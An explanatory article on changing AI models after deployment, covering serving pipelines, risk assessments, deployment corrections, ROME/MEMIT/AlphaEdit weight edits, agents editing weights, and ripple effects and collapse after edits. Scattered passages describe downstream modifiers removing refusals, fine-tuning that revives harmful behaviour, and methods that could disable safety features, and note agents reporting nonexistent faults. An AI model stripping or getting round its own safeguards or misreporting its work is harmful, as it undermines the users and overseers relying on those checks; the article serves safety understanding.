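# Changing AI models after deployment: edits, new failures and change control

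## What can change in a deployed model, and what its risk assessment covers

Post-deployment modification means any change to an AI model, or to the software that serves it, after people have begun to use it. Companies that run large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely make such changes to correct errors, remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, repair bad behaviour or cut running costs. Before release, the larger developers test their models for dangerous abilities and for how easily users can get around the restrictions. The results apply to the model as it was when tested, and whether they still apply after a change depends on what changed.

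### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, and a customer types: "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

The serving software, which is ordinary program code, receives the question. It also loads the model onto processors, shares those processors among many customers and sends back the replies. Before the question, it inserts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The customer normally never sees these instructions, which here might tell the chatbot to refer questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist. In many services, a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, then checks the text for dangerous requests and can stop the exchange.

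Next the tokenizer cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers, so if an engineer swaps in a tokenizer with a slightly different list, the same question reaches the model as a different input.

Most of a model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusted. They define a calculation that turns the sequence of tokens into a score for every token that could come next. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about ibuprofen, as well as its trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Some services add an adapter, a small extra set of weights for one job, which shifts the scores without changing the original weights.

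Decoding settings then determine how the software picks a token from the scores. The best known of them is the temperature, *T*. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented example, a chatbot has two candidates for the first word of its answer: "Ask", with a score of 2, and "Yes", with a score of 0. With the same weights, it opens with "Yes" about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 27% at 2. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A second safety classifier may then check the answer and replace it with a refusal.

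Weights, adapters, tokenizer, system prompt, decoding settings and classifiers are model artifacts, the stored files or settings that determine how the deployed model behaves. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue of ways general-purpose AI can cause harm and of known countermeasures, distinguishes the model from the system that contains it. Its example is ChatGPT, a system that combines a language model with a content filter. The pharmacy's customer also deals with the whole system, so a change to any part of it can affect the answer.

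There is evidence that the parts outside the weights affect safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which changing the temperature alone substantially shifted the safety measurements of fine-tuned models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats the choice of inference mode as a possible cause of safety changes in a released model, and tests it on Qwen3, which has a switch that makes it write out its reasoning before it answers. The switch doesn't change the weights, so a difference between the two modes cannot come from retraining. Gipiškis and colleagues also list sensitivity to separators, capital letters and spacing in the prompt as a risk source in its own right, since small variations can change a model's performance considerably.

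### Kinds of change, and who makes them

Gipiškis and colleagues note that people can reconfigure a general-purpose model by changing its weights or by changing only its inputs. People can also change the software around the model. Any of these changes can come from the developer who trained the model, a hosting company that runs it on its own machines, or a downstream modifier, meaning anyone who changes a model that someone else developed. The table gives typical examples.

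| What changes | Developer | Hosting company | Downstream modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning (further training), unlearning, direct weight edits | Quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory) | Fine-tuning on own data, adapters, removal of refusals |
| Instructions | A new default system prompt | A different template for joining system prompt and question | Own system prompt, added reference documents |
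| Surrounding software | Classifier thresholds, default temperature, usage limits | New serving software, shorter maximum input | Own filters, connections to other tools |

What users can change depends on how they get the model. A pharmacy that rents access to a model over the internet can write its own system prompt, and can fine-tune the model if the developer offers that service. If it downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, it can change everything in the table. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, therefore advises developers to keep records of who has access to a model, how they access it, and where each copy runs.

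No developer could keep such a record for open-weight models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted roughly 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The study then selected a varied handful for each model, including fine-tunes for programming and cybersecurity, models with edited weights, and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. The selection favoured models with good public documentation, so it is a poor guide to the average derivative. But the count alone shows that the original developer's tests cover a small part of what people run.

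### What the assessment covers

A model's assessed risk profile is the set of risks, and limits on those risks, that an evaluation established for one particular configuration. Configuration here includes the serving software and every artifact used to turn a question into an answer.

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier tested the chatbot at a temperature of 0.5, with a certain system prompt and the output classifier switched on, and found dangerous dosage advice in one out of a thousand replies. If the supplier then changes the logo on the chat window, the figure still holds, because nothing that affects the replies has changed. If it raises the temperature to 1, the figure might still hold, but someone has to justify keeping it or run the test again. If it switches the classifier off to speed up the replies, the test no longer supports the figure at all, because the classifier may have been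 catching most of the dangerous advice.

The same logic applies to much graver risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, for example in biology and chemistry. According to the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the "High" level of such an ability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. The decision to deploy therefore depends on both the model and its safeguards, so a change that weakens a safeguard undermines that decision even if the model becomes no more capable. OpenAI rightly commits to reassessing safeguards on an ongoing basis.

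One measure that Gipiškis and colleagues list is giving red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, access to the final version before release. They reason that late fine-tuning can introduce vulnerabilities that tests on an earlier version would miss. Fine-tuning a month after release can do the same, and the red team may have stopped testing by then.

They also point out that tests can miss a model's dangerous abilities because its safety training makes it refuse to show them. A clean test result may therefore reflect the refusals more than any lack of ability. If a later change weakens the refusals, even by accident, the deployed model could show a dangerous ability that nobody measured.

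A developer cannot infer from good performance that an updated model is still safe. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models stay safe after seemingly harmless adaptation, found that fine-tuned models often followed prompts as well as before and produced output of equal or better quality, while harmful behaviour returned.

Developers have rules about when to reassess a model, but some are based mainly on growth in ability. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' published safety frameworks, quotes a trigger that applies when a model does notably better on automated tests in risky domains, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms). Another quoted passage sets a goal of evaluating quarterly, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. A new system prompt or a correction to a single fact would fall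 far below either threshold, but it could still make the model comply with a request it used to refuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a different gap at Google DeepMind, whose framework includes a commitment to update its list of risk domains at least once a year but does not describe how a risk discovered during use would lead to a new analysis.

Sometimes a deployed model becomes more dangerous without any change to its weights. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Software agents built on the model, which used to stall several minutes into each hour, become practical, and an opposition group uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the limit for nearly all customers. The old limit had been reducing a risk, although nobody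 had listed it as a safeguard.

### Repair, restriction or withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues explain why even a cautious developer cannot always leave a deployed model alone. Tests before release will miss some dangers, and others appear only later, as people find new ways to get more out of a model or as the developer issues updates without assessing them. Their paper is an early and fairly complete account of what a developer can then do. It groups these "deployment corrections" into limits on particular users, on how often people may use the model, on its abilities or features, and on the purposes it may serve, plus shutdown.

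The pharmacy's chatbot might learn a wrong fact and tell customers that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. Blocking individual users wouldn't help, because the people at risk are ordinary customers asking an ordinary question. Capping the number of questions would reduce how many people get the bad advice but wouldn't correct it. An output filter is quick to install and could catch any reply that names both drugs, but it may miss a reply that uses a brand name. The error would also stay in the weights and affect the next application that lacks the filter. The pharmacy could forbid medical questions, but the chatbot would lose most of its usefulness. Taking the model down would end the harm at once, but it would also end all the model's other uses.

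Shutting down a model is least disruptive soon after its release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that produced false statements, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many users to depend on it. Once hospitals or utilities have built a model into their work, withdrawing it suddenly can cause serious harm, and customers may leave for a less careful competitor. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, and the developer may not know whether it has the same fault.

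The remaining option is to change the model, in this case by correcting the fact. If it works, every user gets the right answer and nobody loses the service. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes the cause. Filters and access limits are mostly containment. Remediation may require changes to the model, which take time, so a sensible developer would often restrict first and repair afterwards. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a filter or usage limit changes the configuration and is therefore also a post-deployment modification. However, it is easier to inspect and switch off than a change spread across millions of weights.

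Repairs can also be less complete than they appear. The framework lists removing dangerous capabilities as an option, with fine-tuning among the methods. But O'Brien and colleagues concede in a footnote that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a partial repair, an adapter meant to restore safe behaviour after downstream fine-tuning. With the adapter in place, attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded 28.44% of the time on average across five model families, 11.48 percentage points less than without it.

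The 2023 framework applies only where the developer, or another party upstream of the users, controls access to the model, a limit stated at the outset. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. The framework is also a plan, illustrated with hypothetical incidents, and includes no measurements of how well any of the corrections work.

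### When the remedy is itself a source of risk

Gipiškis and colleagues sort their catalogue into risk sources and risk management measures, but briefly note that some measures "can be sources of risks themselves". Their own entries support this, and it is the main difficulty with changing a deployed model.

Safety training, for instance, is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests, but according to the catalogue, too much of it makes the model also refuse harmless requests that resemble them. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, but past some point more of this training can lower the model's resistance to new attacks. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on new tasks can make it lose the ability to do old ones. Methods for finding which parts of a network carry a safety-related feature can help a developer strengthen that feature, but they can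 equally help someone disable it.

One entry fits the pharmacy's problem almost exactly. If a model meant to give factual health information has learned something false, the provider can locate the internal representation responsible and modify it by changing individual weights or whole layers. Gipiškis and colleagues label this measure experimental, meaning that it appears to have an effect but its drawbacks are not yet well understood. For example, the corrected chatbot might now warn people against a safe combination of drugs, give the wrong dose of a related drug, or stop referring difficult cases to the pharmacist. These new errors could go unnoticed because no one complained about those answers before the repair, which leaves no particular reason to check them afterward.

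O'Brien and colleagues want testing to show that the original fault is gone and that the repair "has not caused new issues". Checking the original fault is manageable, because whoever reported it can ask the same question again. There is no ready list of questions for finding new issues, so the developer has to work out from the nature of the change which other answers it could have affected.

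## How a direct weight edit is computed

A direct weight edit is a calculated change to selected weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour without general retraining. The calculation also determines which other inputs the edit will affect, so it is a sensible place to start looking for new errors.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has learned that Tarvanol, an invented painkiller, contains paracetamol, when it contains ibuprofen. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Tarvanol), a relation (contains) and an object (paracetamol). The edit has to change the object to ibuprofen, however a customer phrases the question, without changing the chatbot's other knowledge of medicines.

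### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every token's vector (a list of numbers). Within a layer, the attention mechanism moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. The MLP first turns the token's vector into a new vector, *k*. A matrix of weights, *W*, then converts *k* into an output, *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

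*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats *W* as a store in which the key *k* represents the subject and the value *v* carries what the model recalls about it. Every key uses the same numbers in *W*, and a key halfway between two others returns a value halfway between theirs. An edit for Tarvanol therefore also affects any subject whose key points partly in the same direction.

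### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, on this idea. To find out which layers matter, they first used a procedure called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors as it predicted "Seattle". Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

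Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the MLPs contributed far more than attention (6.6 points against 1.6 at their peaks), so ROME edits an MLP in a middle layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer without repeating the tracing.

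Next, ROME computes the key for the subject, *k*<sub>\*</sub>. It generates 50 short random texts, adds the subject's name to the end of each, runs them through the model and averages the keys at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before "Tarvanol".

ROME finds the new value, *v*<sub>\*</sub>, by gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing error that is also used in ordinary training. It adjusts a trial vector until the model, with that vector as the MLP's output, completes "Tarvanol contains" with "ibuprofen". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Tarvanol is a", so that the model still describes Tarvanol as a painkiller. No weights have changed at this point.

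The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

- *W* is the old matrix and *W*′ the edited one.
- *v*<sub>\*</sub> − *Wk*<sub>\*</sub> is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the layer returns now.
- *C* = *KK*<sup>⊤</sup>, where the columns of *K* are keys. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text, so it records which directions keys commonly use. *C*<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.
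- The sign ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is the gap divided by a single number, which scales the edit so that *W*′*k*<sub>\*</sub> equals *v*<sub>\*</sub> exactly.

Of the many matrices that would send *k*<sub>\*</sub> to *v*<sub>\*</sub>, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. It leaves a recognisable pattern, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

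### Why related facts move too

The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*:

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that *k* receives. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it.

Take a store with only two dimensions, in which *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The edit should make *k*<sub>\*</sub> = (1, 0) return *v*<sub>\*</sub> = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), the divisor is 1, and the new matrix is

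$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so it still returns (0, 1). But the related key (0.8, 0.6) receives 0.8 of the edit, so its output moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

The matrix *C* can soften this. Suppose the sampled text had contained the related key nine times for every appearance of the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). ROME would then work harder to preserve it:

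| Key | Output before | Output after, *C* = identity | Output after, related key common in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), perpendicular | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) |
| (0.8, 0.6), related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) |

The layer's output for the related key now changes much less, but its output for the perpendicular key, which the edit did not affect before, changes by nearly the full edit in the opposite direction. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to avoid this interference, but ROME still protects keys that are common in the sample by allowing larger changes to the outputs for rare ones.

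So locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, depends on how much the model's keys overlap. If the keys for "Tarvanol" and "Tarvanol Plus" overlap heavily, the repaired chatbot may also claim that Tarvanol Plus contains ibuprofen. An engineer can compute the overlap for any list of related products before making the edit. The overlap predicts the change at only one layer, since later layers transform it further, but it would help the pharmacy choose which answers to check.

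### Measuring whether an edit worked

Researchers usually report efficacy, generalisation and locality. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the exact statement edited, and generalisation is the share that also succeed on paraphrases. To measure locality, which many papers call specificity, they test subjects that the edit should not have affected.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records for testing edits. Each record contains a false statement to write into the model, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit passes the efficacy test if the edited model gives the new object (medicine) a higher probability than the old one (physics). The locality test checks that the old object still has the higher probability for neighbouring subjects it is true of, such as other physicists.

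On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for locality. Its locality score is only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model, which scores 78.1% because it doesn't know all the neighbouring facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy, but its locality fell to 40.4%. Capping how far each weight could move during fine-tuning kept locality at 70.3%, but generalisation dropped to 48.7%.

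Locality scores depend heavily on which questions the testers choose. An older test set, zsRE, pairs each edit with a random unrelated question. The methods Meng and colleagues compared all scored within about a point of the unedited model on zsRE, but several did badly on CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects. A pharmacy would learn almost nothing about the locality of its Tarvanol edit by asking an unrelated question, such as what the capital of France is.

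Comparing the probabilities of two answers is also a poor way to judge the text a customer would read. In one test, 15 volunteers compared passages written after edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from the capped fine-tuning, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent. ROME also stores a fact in one direction only. After the edit, the chatbot may answer that Tarvanol contains ibuprofen but still leave Tarvanol out when a customer asks which brands contain ibuprofen.

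### Many edits, and protected keys

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, writes thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. Within a layer it stacks the new keys as columns of a matrix *K*<sub>1</sub> and the new values as columns of *V*<sub>1</sub>. A third matrix, *K*<sub>0</sub>, holds the keys of knowledge to preserve, which in practice come from about 100,000 facts taken at random from Wikipedia. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give the change to *W* as

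$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

MEMIT minimises the sum of the error on the new facts and the error on the old ones, whereas ROME requires each new fact to come out exactly right. In the two-dimensional example, with *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>⊤</sup> equal to the identity, the edited key would move only halfway under MEMIT, to (0.5, 0.5). Developers can put more weight on the new facts, but Fang and colleagues argue that existing methods give them too much and that the damage builds up over successive edits.

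Their own method, AlphaEdit, tries to remove the trade-off. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0. Any change of the form Δ*P* then has no effect on the protected keys, since (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*<sub>0</sub> = *WK*<sub>0</sub>. The edit can only use directions that the protected keys leave free. With *R* = *V*<sub>1</sub> − *WK*<sub>1</sub> for the gaps, *K*<sub>p</sub> for the keys of earlier edits and *I* for the identity matrix, the final change is

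$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

The small example shows a drawback of this protection. If AlphaEdit protects the related key (0.8, 0.6), the only free direction is the one perpendicular to it. Leaving aside the *I* term, which limits the size of the change, the edit still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the output for the related key unchanged. But it sends the unprotected key (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33). Protecting that key as well would leave no free direction, so no edit would be possible.

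In a real layer, 100,000 sampled keys leave hardly any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>⊤</sup> below 0.01). This makes the guarantee approximate, and it covers only what the sample represents. The sample consists of Wikipedia facts, so the method does not specifically protect a chatbot's habit of referring difficult questions to a pharmacist.

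Still, AlphaEdit clearly improved on earlier methods when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights:

| Llama 3 8B on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

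Even with the projection, locality fell by more than 20 points. The advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model. On GPT-J, an older model, MEMIT reached 98.6% efficacy and 63.6% locality without projection.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and locality as the original paper on the models it used. On other models, the results varied. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2, and it raised Phi-3 only from 46.4% to 48.9%. They suspect that differences in model design explain this. For example, Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the token's vector, whereas the formula assumes that the layer adds the output unchanged. They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even where the scores matched the original paper's, though they could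 not rule out a fault in the published code. Beyond roughly 5,000 edits, the models performed worse and made fewer correct refusals.

### Leaving the original weights alone

Memory-based editing avoids the overlap problem in *W* by leaving *W* unchanged. The system keeps corrections in a separate store. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as routing the affected inputs around the weights. For the pharmacy, a selector would check whether a question concerns Tarvanol's ingredients. If it does, the stored correction determines the answer. Otherwise, the original model replies as before.

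Locality then depends on the selector, which will apply the Tarvanol correction to Tarvanol Plus if it is too broad and miss a customer who misspells the name if it is too narrow. Like an output filter, the stored correction is easy to remove but leaves the false fact in the weights.

### AI agents that edit weights

All the methods so far follow a fixed procedure and need someone to specify the wrong fact and its replacement. In November 2026 several groups tested whether an AI agent could diagnose a fault and work out the edit itself. The agent inspects the weights, writes code to change them and runs the model a limited number of times, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT named this "weight-space programming" in a 2 November blog post. In their best-known result, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. *Can an LLM Actually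 Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the small model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after changes to 0.016% of its weights.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* that the edit mainly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops before it finished an answer, so the large gain does not mean that the agent taught the model mathematics. Takehi and colleagues had much less success with a model that lacked such an obvious defect.

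Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches with the same agent on two Qwen models and seven tests, allowing 50 requests to the model in each search. One edit changed 1,023 values and raised the small model's MATH-500 score by 29.45 percentage points. Two other searches on the same model and test each changed over a million values, and raised the score by 5.00 and 27.30 points. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, and repeating a search may produce quite a different edit.

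In six of the 16 searches, the agent kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. That caution was justified for the larger model, which has 9 billion weights. One candidate edit to it gained almost 30 points on the mathematics problems used during the search but lost 0.35 points on new ones. None of the seven tests measured whether the edited models still refused harmful requests.

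In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models edit their own weights. The best edit by Qwen3.5-27B raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on practice problems hidden from the model, and in five of the first eight sessions the model then withdrew. Each session started again from the original weights, so the result doesn't show that edits can safely build on one another, even though Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over these sessions.

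Smaller models did worse under an earlier protocol without the independent check. The 9-billion-weight version was intact when it tried to improve itself, but the edit it submitted cut its accuracy on the problems from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which left the copy unable to solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, edited the copy until it solved 33% of the problems. Li and colleagues question how much an agent adds here. In their vision models, a short script that sets unusually large rows to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the score lost to the same kind of damage. They acknowledge that their models differ from Qwen, so a script might not do as well on it.

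Li and colleagues' own study has the most informative controls. They planted faults, such as weights stored in the wrong order, in four image-processing models and mixed in models without faults. Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether anything was wrong and repair any fault, using at most 50 runs of the model. Except in one early round, they did not tell Claude in the instructions whether a fault existed. They counted a model as repaired if it regained at least 80% of the lost score.

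| Outcome over 183 runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Faulty models repaired | 123 of 162 |
| Faulty models passed as sound | 12 of 162 |
| Intact models edited | 0 of 21 |

All 12 missed faults were in models without a usable record of what their internal activity normally looks like. When the researchers supplied such a record for one of these models, the agent missed none. Four agents also reported faults that did not exist. Only one of them made an edit based on its false report. That model had a different fault, and the edit did not change the score.

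After seeing the agents' solutions, Li and colleagues wrote a script that repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, while the agent repaired 33. On 15 models with five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 and the unchanged script repaired only four. An agent is therefore most useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to look for. The planted faults were cleaner than real ones are likely to be, and the study did not allow the simplest check, which is to compare the faulty model with the original. A developer that has kept the original should make that comparison before letting an agent edit anything.

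Language models seem harder to repair. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set agents 42 tasks and scored them from 0 to 1, with deductions for damage to other abilities. On repair tasks, which included removing repetitive output and excessive agreement with the user, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57, but on only nine of the 13 tasks. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at distinguishing difficult edits from impossible ones, which need knowledge the model never had. These scores are lower bounds because runs flagged by the automatic audit counted as zero pending human review, which had not yet taken place.

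Ahmed also cautions that an agent may find a successful edit by trial and error, without understanding the weights. The edit can still be useful, but the engineer would have no reliable account of what else it might change. With ROME, an engineer can at least calculate the overlap with other keys at the edited layer.

### Use in deployed products

None of these studies reports a developer using direct weight edits in a product, whether by formula or by agent, but a company could be making such edits without announcing them. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training.

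## What direct edits and knowledge removal break or leave behind

If the Tarvanol edit works, the pharmacy's chatbot will answer that the painkiller contains ibuprofen. Its related advice then has to change too. Ibuprofen can make some blood pressure medicines less effective, so customers who take them need a warning that they wouldn't need with paracetamol. If the chatbot names ibuprofen but keeps giving the old advice, the edit will pass its test while leaving those customers at risk.

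### Implied facts that don't change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, named these consequences ripple effects and built a test for them, RippleEdits. It contains 4,000 edits, with about 19 to 27 follow-up questions per edit on average. The questions are of six types, shown here with the Tarvanol edit:

| Type | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
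|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which brands contain ibuprofen? | The list now includes Tarvanol |
| Composition through the new object | Does Tarvanol's ingredient affect blood pressure medicine? | Changes to match ibuprofen |
| Composition through another subject | What does the painkiller in the travel kit (Tarvanol) contain? | Ibuprofen |
| Subject alias | What does Tarvanol contain, under the name it has abroad? | Ibuprofen |
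| Preservation | What else does Tarvanol contain? | Still caffeine |
| Relation specificity | Who makes Tarvanol? | The same company as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method. The edits carried over to aliases at least 86.8% of the time in every setting, but accuracy was much lower on other types of question. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each kind of composition.

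Relation specificity was 37.6%, which is arguably more worrying. It measures whether the edit preserved other facts about the same subject, all of which the model had known. A pharmacy that corrects Tarvanol's ingredient should therefore also recheck the model's answers about the drug's dose, manufacturer and age limit.

Facts about well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation fell from 53.8% for randomly chosen facts to 5.5% for facts about well-known subjects, probably because more of the model's knowledge depends on them. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the wrong answers that LLaMA, an open-weight model, gave after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering with phrases such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

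The method with the best results left the model's weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that", and LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME. The pharmacy could do much the same by adding a line about Tarvanol to the system prompt.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats part of the test on newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but does not clearly show whether they do better. Each score covers only the edits that worked, which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100, and the paper warns against comparing scores based on such different sets of edits. The same warning applies to the original results, since a method that succeeds only on easy edits may score well on their consequences.

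### Edits with no agreed right answer

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often nobody knows the right answer to every follow-up question about an edit. RippleEdits relies on those answers being known. The paper treats editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of which other beliefs a rational person should change after learning something new.

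Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. A test of the edited model would need a correct probability for "Obama is American", and there is no accepted way to find one. Hase and colleagues point out that ordinary edits have the same problem. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where he or she lives instead.

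The Tarvanol edit is also ambiguous. The manufacturer may have changed the recipe, so that old packets still contain paracetamol, or the chatbot may have been wrong all along, and every packet ever sold contains ibuprofen. The two cases call for different advice, but the edit is worded the same way in both. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context, because most editing methods receive one prompt and one answer, without a source or an explanation.

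They also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may reproduce the beliefs of different speakers, depending on the preceding text. An edit could then correct the answer in a customer conversation but leave it wrong in a draft leaflet.

To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts. They also fitted a statistical model to the same data to calculate the exact probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each related fact after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

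The argument is strongest against artificial tests, which mostly insert falsehoods into a model, so that the test designers have to decide what would follow from them. The pharmacy's correction is true, so a pharmacist can look up most of its consequences. But someone still has to list them, because neither the editing method nor a standard test does so.

### Collapse after one edit

An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to its subject. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit sometimes left a model unable to write a sentence.

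Running a full set of tests after each of many thousands of edits would have taken too long, so they used perplexity as a quick check. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. They applied each edit separately to a fresh copy of the model:

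| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity before, and after the worst edit | Score on PIQA, a common-sense test (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% |
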